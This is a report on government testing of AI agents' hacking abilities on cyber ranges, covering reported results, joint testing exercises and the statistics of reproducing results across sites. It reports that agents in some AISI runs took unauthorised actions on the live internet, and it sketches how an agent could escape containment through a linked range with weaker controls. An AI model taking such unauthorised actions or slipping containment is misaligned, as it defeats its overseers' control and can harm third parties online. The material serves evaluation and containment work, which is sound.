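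The surest remedy is to share the machines as well as the description. The survey of 107 publications suggests bundling a scenario file with saved images of the machines and any threat data it uses, which removes most of the translator's choices. Sharing images is slower, as Vallaots's transfers between Estonia and the Czech Republic showed, and ranges with different virtualisation software may have to convert them. But each site would copy them only once per version of the test, which seems acceptable for a network of 32 machines.

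Even identical machines can behave differently if one site runs too many of them on the same server. Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) deliberately overloaded their hardware with parallel copies of an experiment and used system measurements to check whether the copies were still running properly. Institutes could record similar measurements during AI runs and discard any run in which the server was overloaded.

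The most direct evidence comes from *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* (Tarman, Rollins and colleagues, 2021). Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had simulated an attacker scanning 24 devices on a power company's network while intrusion-detection software was running. A team at Texas A&M University repeated the experiment with the same software versions on a different platform, which used containers instead of virtual machines. Each site ran every version of the experiment 100 times. When the attacker scanned the devices in a fixed order and the network lost no data, the two sites' records of the ports it discovered matched throughout. When the order was random and 10 per cent of the data was lost, the results were similar but not identical.

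Two quite different platforms produced the same result, which is encouraging. But the attacker was a scanning tool with fixed settings. An AI agent chooses its next step from what it has just seen, so a small difference early on could change its later steps.

To get matching results, the teams also had to agree on which devices had open ports, the order of the scan and the exact firewall commands, which the original paper and shared configuration files had not settled. At first their results differed considerably because one team restarted the intrusion detection software between runs and the other did not, so traffic left over from one run could affect the alerts in the next. They found the cause only after exchanging their alert files and recordings of network traffic. Institutes that share an AI test would need to exchange the same kinds of records and write the reset procedure into the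 scenario file.

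## How do governments test AI intrusion on ranges today?

An AI agent can take a different route each time it attacks the same network, so testers learn little from one run. Britain's AISI gives each model several runs, usually ten, and reports how many reached the end and how far the agent got on average. It has published results for three named ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network, Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy imitates a harder company network, which two OpenAI models solved in late 2026.

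### What AISI measures

The Last Ones is a range with about 20 machines on four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The agent starts with access to the network and must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, so testers can follow an agent's progress even if it never reaches the database. Testers can count steps only because experts arranged the weaknesses in a fixed sequence, so the intended route is known before the agent starts.

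The agent works from Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security-testing tools. Its simple scaffold has the model reason before each command. During a long run, software condenses the earlier part of the record so that the model can keep going.

AISI usually reports the number of steps a model completed, while NIST reports the step it reached. The two numbers match only if the agent skips no steps. An agent that found a shortcut from step 8 to step 15 would reach step 15 but complete nine steps.

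The steps also differ in how long they would take a human expert. In AISI's study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. If the agent completed the steps in order, the last ten would take the expert about 8 hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each of the first 22. An agent that completes the first 16 steps has therefore done well under half of the work, measured in expert time.

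AISI's later reports raise the estimated human time from 14 hours to 20. A change of that size suggests that these estimates are only a rough guide to difficulty.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps and also starts after the attacker has gained access. It includes ordinary IT systems as well as industrial equipment, and Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the IT sections in April 2026. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Similarly, a test in which an agent never gets past the electricity company's office network doesn't show whether it could open the breakers.

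Neither range had active defenders or defensive software when AISI published these results.

### Token budgets and the first seven models

The study tested seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed an average of 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

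Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The relationship was roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and, in AISI's April report, 16 steps at 100 million, a gain of about 6 steps for a tenfold increase in budget. If steps rise with the logarithm of the budget, doubling it, say from 50 million tokens to 100 million, would add nearly two steps.

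The number of runs also varied. Opus 4.6 had ten runs at the full budget, but several older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and only five of up to 100 million. AISI never gave GPT-4o more than 10 million tokens. It had little reason to give more tokens to a model that made very little progress, but its comparisons at the largest budget rest on fewer runs for the older models.

### Completed attacks, April to July 2026

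No run in the seven-model study completed The Last Ones. Within a few months, several models had done so:

| Published | Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| April or May 2026 | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
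| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps over ten runs. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If a government published only the average, readers would not learn that the model sometimes took over the whole network.

AISI obtained the May results for Mythos Preview from a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. The number of completed attacks doubled, and the model finished Cooling Tower for the first time. Because the name stayed the same, two governments could test "Claude Mythos Preview" on identical ranges a few weeks apart and get different results from different checkpoints. They would need to record the checkpoint as well as the name.

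The change in GPT-5.5's result is less interesting because a difference of one run could easily be chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its first score as two completions in ten, and AISI later reported three.

In July AISI turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI considered this weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it had only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell from the scores whether an agent had stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

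At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government that already had a suitable range could repeat a ten-run test of Opus 4.6 for less than $1,000 in model usage, so this expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle to governments repeating one another's tests.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Britain and the United States tested together, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. NIST reported that by then four closed models, whose developers control access to them, had completed The Last Ones, the best in seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

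### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

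AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times from 10 to 13 November 2026, and it succeeded in every run. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. It might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, so a fixed list of steps would have made little sense. Its main results are the number of solved runs, the time and the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

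According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The results are still strong evidence that the models can move through a well-secured network without a planned path, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

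This kind of mistake would be especially troublesome in a common test. If a second government built Zero Energy from the same design and configured it correctly, its agents would face a harder task and might score lower, and the two governments could easily attribute the difference to the models. AISI plans to separate the two problems in the next version by testing agents from one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold inside.

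Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to attacks. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can convert a score on one into a score on the other.

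AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models but plans to test other companies' models. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A few well-documented successes can show that a model meets such a criterion.

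### When agents nearly always succeed

A range is most informative about models that sometimes solve it and sometimes fail. GPT-6.2 Astra might have solved a much harder network just as reliably, and perfect scores can't show whether it is better than GPT-6 Astra. The two models' times and costs differ, but a provider can change both by adding faster hardware or cutting its prices. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero shows that it did worse than the Astra models, but not how close it came to succeeding.

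The Last Ones was already approaching this limit in July, since an average of 28.5 steps left room for only 3.5 more. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models.

Perfect scores also make it harder for governments to check whether two ranges are equivalent. If a model succeeded in every run at both sites, its results would hide even a considerable difference between them. Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 would be a better choice on The Last Ones, because either could score higher or lower. With an open-weight model, institutes could also repeat the check on the same model a year later, because its developer cannot alter or withdraw the copies they have already downloaded.

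Adding defenders is the obvious way to make ranges harder again. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues for this after repeating a RAND study of capture-the-flag challenges. In the RAND study, people with access to 2025 chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, later solved every challenge in under an hour using two models from early 2026. Solving them all cost less than $20, and its supervisors gave it hardly any technical guidance.

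Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Their own experiments used capture-the-flag challenges, so they rely on AISI's results with Mythos Preview for evidence about ranges. Their recommendation still seems right, because success on an undefended network is weak evidence that an AI could break into a well-defended company.

But adding defenders would make results harder to compare. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If Britain used an experienced blue team and France used trainees, the same agent would probably get further in France. Automated defenders would be easier to copy between sites, but an agent might then succeed by exploiting a weakness in that particular software. AISI has said since April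 that it plans to add active monitoring and real-time response.

RAND's team also saw one AI model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. In a comparison, the later model would get credit for the earlier one's work. Resetting the machines between runs prevents this, but on linked ranges testers would have to reset them at every site.

### What other governments have disclosed

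The main American disclosure about a range is the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which used The Last Ones, a range that AISI built. NIST's report gives a single set of ten runs, not separate British and American ones, so it can't show whether the two governments would have obtained the same result independently.

The report also places models on a common scale that combines many tests and accounts for the difficulty of each task. Kimi K3's position on that scale is based only on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on exploiting known flaws in software from the Chrome browser. The position does not include the range result, so it does not show how Kimi K3 performed over a long attack.

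In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework could give the government many more test results, but other countries can compare these with their own only if they also receive the test conditions. By October CAISI, the American testing centre, had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

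France has a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, but evidence of its work on ranges is harder to find. In May 2026, the French cybersecurity body Campus Cyber (2026) described Mythos Preview's improvement as probably real, subject to an independent European assessment. This suggests that Campus Cyber knew of no such assessment from INESIA, though INESIA may have done unpublished work. AISI had reported its own results a month earlier, so Campus Cyber apparently did not consider a British test enough to confirm the improvement. Its caution is a good reason to let a second institute repeat the runs.

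Other members of the International Network have tested agents' cybersecurity skills in a joint exercise, but such tests do not require a range.

### Keeping agents inside linked ranges

In August 2026 AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in 10 of 122 range runs had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Such behaviour is more dangerous when sites are connected, because an agent may be able to leave through the site with the weakest controls. Suppose the electricity company's office is on a northern range that blocks internet access, and its control room is on a southern range that allows it. An agent that starts in the north could cross the tunnel and reach the internet from the south. The northern operator might see only permitted traffic between the two halves of the scenario.

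Stopping an agent would also be harder. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US government guidance, covers shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence, notifying the government and checking containment before agents resume work. On an integrated range, operators in two countries would have to do all of this together. Before the first run, they would need to agree on who may cut the tunnel and whether each may shut down machines on the other's range.

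Institutes that share only a scenario file avoid the risk of an agent crossing from one site to another, and each can disable internet access on its own range, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

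## What happened when several governments ran the same AI cyber tests?

In 2025, government testers in Britain, Australia and the European Union gave the same two AI models the same hacking tasks. These tests made up the cybersecurity half of the International Network's third joint exercise. The Network published the first results at a meeting in Vancouver that July. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

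The tasks in the exercise were short puzzles that ran in containers. The exercise did not use national cyber ranges, and its participants did not link their systems. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the testers mainly wanted to understand problems of method, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in a test could greatly affect its results. They weren't trying to rank models, and identified the two they tested only as Model E and Model F.

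### Who ran the tests

AISI led the cybersecurity strand, and Singapore's AI safety institute led the other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Testers from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States belongs to the Network but is not listed among the participants. However, the testers used an American implementation of one set of tasks.

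The governments used two sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks at a professional level, and Intercode has 79 tasks that turned out to be much easier. In both, the agent has to find and submit a flag, a hidden string of text. A flag is either right or wrong, so two institutes have little room to disagree about the score.

The three institutes started with the same settings. An agent had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and had tools to run Bash commands and Python programs. A full set of baseline tests took 1,190 attempts per model. AISI also suggested code for converting each model's messages and tool calls into the standard format of Inspect, its testing software.

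Each institute then varied different settings, which saved time but produced little evidence about reproducibility. Seah and colleagues don't print the three institutes' baseline scores side by side, so readers can't see how closely the British, Australian and EU results agreed on the same test. That comparison would have been the most useful result for a common AI intrusion assessment.

### How far the settings moved the scores

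The testers used a statistical model to separate the effects of the settings, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and between the two benchmarks. NIST has tried a related family of statistical models on results from 22 language models, and found that in many cases these methods measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts on Intercode but only 11 per cent on Cybench. The rates for Model F were about 57 and 8 per cent. Most of the settings had much smaller effects.

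| Setting | What the testers changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent from the lowest to the highest; Model F was less sensitive |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 2.5 million or 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two versions with added reasoning instructions | Average scores up to 6 percentage points lower, with no significant effect overall |
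| Tools | Bash or Python tool removed | Slightly lower scores, with no significant effect overall |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands on Intercode but solved fewer tasks. Model F may have been steadier because it could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens, and only among those that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. Model E had neither restriction. Two institutes could therefore both record a temperature of 1.15 and still run different tests if their other settings differed.

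The report's key findings give the temperature result the wrong way round, stating that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected. AISI's summary repeats the error. The detailed analysis is more credible because the statistical model, the success rates and the count of different commands all indicate that Model E was the one that declined.

Doubling the token limit made almost no difference, even though Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. In 55 per cent of all its attempts, Model E restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next. Model F was more likely to stop early, and reached the limit in only 19 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts.

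To estimate the effect of smaller token budgets, the testers reviewed completed attempts and counted a success only if the agent had achieved it within a given number of tokens. This let them estimate results for many budgets from one set of runs, although an agent that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently. Both models' scores levelled off before 1 million tokens. The testers had no results for Model F on Cybench with 5 million tokens.

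Repeated attempts mattered because the agents were inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

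pass@10 = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

One institute could therefore report 20 per cent and another 89 per cent for the same agent on the same task. The lower figure is better for judging reliability, while the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without being caught.

Extra instructions to reason step by step did not help. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5 per cent to 62.0 with one prompt and 62.8 with another, while Model F's fell from 56.5 to 55.6 and 50.8. The overall effect was not statistically significant, so these drops may be partly chance. The tests compared only two alternative prompts in detail on both models, too few to show that wording seldom matters.

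In the tool test, the testers removed either the Bash or the Python tool from the scaffold but left both programs installed on the machine. They did not correct the prompt, which still listed the missing tool. The agents usually worked around the missing tool, for instance by running Bash commands from inside a Python program. Losing Bash reduced Model E's performance more than Model F's.

The workarounds used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F, which the report describes as increases of 13 and 120 times. Those multiples are hard to believe, because a thirteenfold rise would mean that Model E had used only about 50 million tokens before, but its attempts that reached the 2.5-million limit must have used more than that by themselves. An increase in token use is still plausible.

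### Faults in the test machines

Some agents failed because the test was broken. Intercode's Task 7 required a file from the internet, but the agent's machine could not look up the website's address. Both models failed all ten attempts, although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. In Task 79, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

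The testers searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "service unavailable" and "timeout". They found signs of a fault in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Some of these attempts failed for other reasons. In Task 79, for instance, an agent tried to break a code by factoring a very large number and ran out of time, probably because of its approach rather than a fault in the machine.

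Even so, faults on this scale could change which model looks better. Suppose that every flagged failure would have been a success on a working machine. Applied to the Intercode success rates of 56.5 and 67.5 per cent, this would give:

Model F: 56.5 + 0.40 × 43.5 ≈ 74 per cent

Model E: 67.5 + 0.13 × 32.5 ≈ 72 per cent

Model F would then be slightly ahead. This is an extreme case, and it combines success rates from runs at one temperature with fault rates from runs at another. The true effect was probably much smaller, since Seah and colleagues say the affected tasks could still be solved by other means. But the example shows why two institutes need to compare their faults before comparing scores.

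The testers also had a language model scan the transcripts. It flagged internet access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks, but in very few easy ones. The testers had defined a hard task as one with an average success rate below half, so some tasks may have counted as hard partly because the agent could not download what it needed.

Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is possible and considering whether to exclude those with repeated faults. Institutes would need to agree on the exclusion rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, Australia might drop Task 7 while Britain kept it, and their totals would differ even if every attempt had gone the same way.

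### Lessons for multi-machine ranges

The advice about faults applies best to ranges, and it matters more there. Task 7 was one of 79, so it could lower an Intercode score by little more than one percentage point. But the steps of a range attack usually depend on each other. If the electricity company's login server failed to start, an agent that followed the planned route could complete only the first two of the five steps, even if it was capable of the rest.

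Partners need to take particular care to give agents the same internet access. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents took unauthorised actions online in its own tests. It had resumed most evaluation work by October 2026, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A partner that still allowed open access would be running a different test. Copying every file a scenario needs onto the range would avoid both this difference and the fault in Task 7.

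Models E and F gained almost nothing from a second 2.5 million tokens, but newer models on AISI's ranges kept completing more steps up to 100 million, so the token figure from the earlier models does not apply there. This is probably because the newer models make better use of long runs and a range gives them more to do. Testers can still follow the report's advice to try several token budgets with a comparable model first, but this will cost more on a range.

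Five runs may be too few for a cyber range. The joint exercise averaged its scores over dozens of tasks, which removed much of the effect of chance on any one task, but a range often has only one scenario. If an agent completes that scenario in three of ten runs, a standard 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is about 11 to 60 per cent. Another institute could get six completions out of ten even if there were no real difference between the sites.

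A missing tool could also reduce an agent's success more on a range than on short tasks. On a short task, the agent can spend extra tokens on a workaround and still find the flag, but in a long attack it may then have too few left for the last steps. The small effect on success in the joint exercise is therefore weak evidence that institutes can use different tools.

Scoring will be harder too, because many range steps don't end in a flag. Using a language model to judge the transcripts would be convenient but possibly unreliable. In the other strand of the joint exercise, the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators about agents' behaviour in roughly 23 and 28 per cent of cases. Those judgements concerned safety rather than hacking, so the rates may differ here.

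Models E and F were also weak by current standards. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 frontier models' hacking skills were outpacing the benchmarks built to measure them, and AISI's December results on Zero Energy came from far stronger agents than E and F. A stronger agent might get around a broken tool that stopped Model F. It might also exploit a fault that Model F never found, so testers still have to check for both broken tools and exploitable faults.

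### What the Network agreed afterwards

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published points of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several that match the exercise's lessons. Under these, evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, estimate the uncertainty in their results, and check for problems, for example by reading transcripts.

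Members did not settle how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities. If an institute publishes a range scenario in full, others can repeat the test, but attackers may learn from it and developers may train models on it. Canada's institute has since argued for being open about methods but withholding sensitive details, including some cyber datasets. Trusted governments could exchange those details privately, but outsiders could not then check the results.

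The United States was writing its own guidance at the same time. On 30 January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. An automated benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and uses software to score the answers. The draft guidance is voluntary and applies to language models and agents. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

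The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It builds on the American draft, from which it takes three principles for test design: comparability, realistic conditions and cost control. It is written for third-party evaluators and adds advice on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. It does not cover how to interpret results, which the American draft partly covers, and it refers readers to that draft, among other sources, for agent tests.

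The two documents therefore complement each other but are not independent. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. Another government might reasonably be wary of that, though most of the practices are ordinary good measurement and hard to object to.

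The Network advises evaluators always to score models in the same way, but says that how strictly they standardise prompts and other settings should depend on what they want to learn. They should keep the settings fixed to compare models under equal conditions, but may need to adjust them for each model to find out the most it can do. Two institutes could both follow this advice and still get different results if one spent a week improving its prompts and the other used the standard ones. Institutes running a joint test therefore need to agree on how far to adjust the settings, which the guidance leaves open.

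The guidance also tells evaluators to tune their settings on different tasks from the ones they use for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. Intercode's tasks could be split this way, but a range with only one scenario can't be. If testers adjust the scaffold after watching an agent get stuck at the login server, the agent's next score on the same network will probably be too high. They would need to tune the scaffold on a separate range, with different weaknesses, before the real test.

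Other advice transfers more easily. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the code version, the settings and the company serving the model. The company matters because two companies may serve the same open-weight model with different context lengths, or compressed in a way that makes it less capable. Results can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. Institutes that want to compare ranges should therefore get the model from the same source.

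Network members planned to work on further guidance after the Seoul meeting, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States has continued to issue its own drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, invited comments in November on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from AI, which is a different question from how far an agent can get through a network by itself.

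### Joint cyber tests in 2026

AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention a fourth joint exercise. The clearest example of a later joint cyber test is the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which involved only two Network members.

The preliminary assessment came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and shortly before the planned release of its weights. The testers could run only a small selection of evaluations because of how the model was hosted. On the ExploitBench tasks, which target Chrome's browser engine, NIST reports a score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

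The models ranked in the same order on The Last Ones as on the short tasks. The leading American models came first, then Kimi K3, then GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. This is some evidence that short tasks and a range can rank models the same way, although it comes from very few models.

The results of the two tests did not match entirely, however. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in The Last Ones once, but never gained full control of the browser engine in ExploitBench. An attacker on a weakly defended network often doesn't need to write an advanced exploit, because stolen passwords and known weaknesses are enough. If one government had run only ExploitBench and another only The Last Ones, they could have reached quite different conclusions about how dangerous Kimi K3 was.

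## How closely must ranges match for AI results to be comparable?

An AI agent's score varies from run to run even on an unchanged test. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one model, with the same scaffold, on the same twenty games. The scores averaged 48.5 and ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, though the model's provider may have made hidden changes between evaluations. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that a model's overall score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. An attack on a range is a very long task, and they suggest that longer tasks may amplify such differences.

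If two governments get different scores for the same agent, they need to know how much scores vary at each site before they can tell whether their ranges differ.

### Separating chance from the site

Laboratories that test the same batch of steel or the same blood sample have long had to work out whether their results are comparable. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes the standard method. Each laboratory measures the same sample several times under unchanged conditions, and a statistician works out how much of the variation arises within laboratories and how much between them.

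ASTM (2022), an American standards body, uses repeatability for agreement within one laboratory and reproducibility for agreement between laboratories. The corresponding variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-site variance

Suppose three institutes each run the same agent ten times on their own copy of a 32-step range, and the agent completes an average of 20 steps at the first site, 22 at the second and 26 at the third. If the standard deviation within each site is 5 steps, the repeatability variance is 25.

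The variance of the three averages is 9.33, but that isn't all due to the sites. Even on perfectly matched ranges, averages of ten runs would vary by chance, with a variance of 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. Subtracting this gives the site effect:

between-site variance = 9.33 − 2.5 ≈ 6.8

reproducibility variance ≈ 25 + 6.8 = 31.8

reproducibility standard deviation ≈ √31.8 ≈ 5.6 steps

The formula in NIST's *Reproducibility Standard Deviation* reaches the same answer in one step, as √(9.33 + 25 × 9/10).

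Differences between sites add little to the variation in a single run, raising the standard deviation only from 5 to 5.6 steps. They matter much more for averages, because more runs at the same site reduce the chance variation but not the site effect. The average of ten runs at one site has a standard deviation of about 3.1 steps. With a hundred runs it is still 2.7, and it cannot fall below 2.6 however many runs are added. Thirty runs spread over the three sites would give a standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 2.8 for thirty runs at one site.

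On these figures, if two sites differed as much as those in the example, their ten-run averages for the same agent could easily be 8 steps apart. On perfectly matched ranges, chance alone would still produce gaps of up to about 4.4 steps in 95 per cent of comparisons. A site effect with a standard deviation of one step would raise that limit only to 5.2. Institutes that plan ten runs each therefore gain little by reducing that standard deviation below one step, but a closer match becomes worthwhile if they plan a hundred.

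Three sites are too few to measure the site effect well. In the example, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation of the site averages runs from about 1.6 to 19 steps. If all ten members of the International Network took part, the interval would be much narrower, from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. ISO includes an annex on how many laboratories a study needs.

An agent can't complete more than 32 steps, so strong agents' scores bunch together near that limit and make a range look more repeatable than it does for middling agents. ISO's procedure includes a check on whether variation depends on the average score, so institutes should test agents of different strengths. One laboratory procedure, in a report from National Academies Press, discards outliers before estimating precision. In an intrusion assessment, though, a run that takes over the whole network may be the most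 important result even if it happens only one time in ten, so testers should discard it only if they find a fault.

Agreement between sites doesn't prove that their scores are right, either. ISO calls closeness to an accepted reference value "trueness" and treats it separately from precision. ASTM says its type of study can help estimate bias only when accepted reference values exist, and none exists for an AI agent's hacking skill. If three institutes all used the same poor scaffold, they could agree closely on a score that is too low.

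Counts of completed attacks are less informative than the average number of steps completed. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed three. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time by chance, so these counts don't show that either model was better. If one model completes three of ten runs, another has to complete at least nine for that probability to fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even if the models' true success rates were 60 and 30 per cent, testers would need more than 40 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

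### Four ways to share a test

Governments could arrange a common assessment in four main ways, which differ in what they hold constant.

| Arrangement | Held constant | Can drift | Partners need to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government tests and shares its results | The range, staff and procedure | The range and the model between one test and the next | All test conditions and the result of every run |
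| Several governments use one range remotely | The machines, reset procedure and step checks | Each government's scaffold and model settings; the range between bookings | Scaffolds and settings; the host's record of changes |
| Each site rebuilds the same scenario | The scenario file, and the machines if sites share images | Hardware, workload, substituted parts and resets | Image versions, system measurements and faults |
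| One scenario spans linked sites | The division of machines between the sites | Everything at both sites, and the connection | Who hosts what, delays, interruptions and both sites' logs |

Sharing one government's results is the cheapest arrangement, and it avoids having to reconcile differences between sites. But nobody can estimate from a single site how much the site itself affected the score, so other governments have to rely on good disclosure and trust that the range and its staff did not distort the result. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers reported different scores for the same model on the same test and readers couldn't tell why. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also fits this arrangement, since Britain and the United States published only one set of runs, and NIST doesn't say who hosted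 them.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments, and for the model's developer. A public report could give the average number of steps, the uncertainty and the token budget, and allied institutes could receive the attack path and the full transcripts.

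If several governments test remotely on one range, they can learn how much their own methods affect the scores, but not whether a different range would produce similar scores. Each government would use its own scaffold and access to the model, unless the partners standardised those too. The host also has to keep the range unchanged. If it installs a security update between the British and French runs, the two teams will have attacked different networks.

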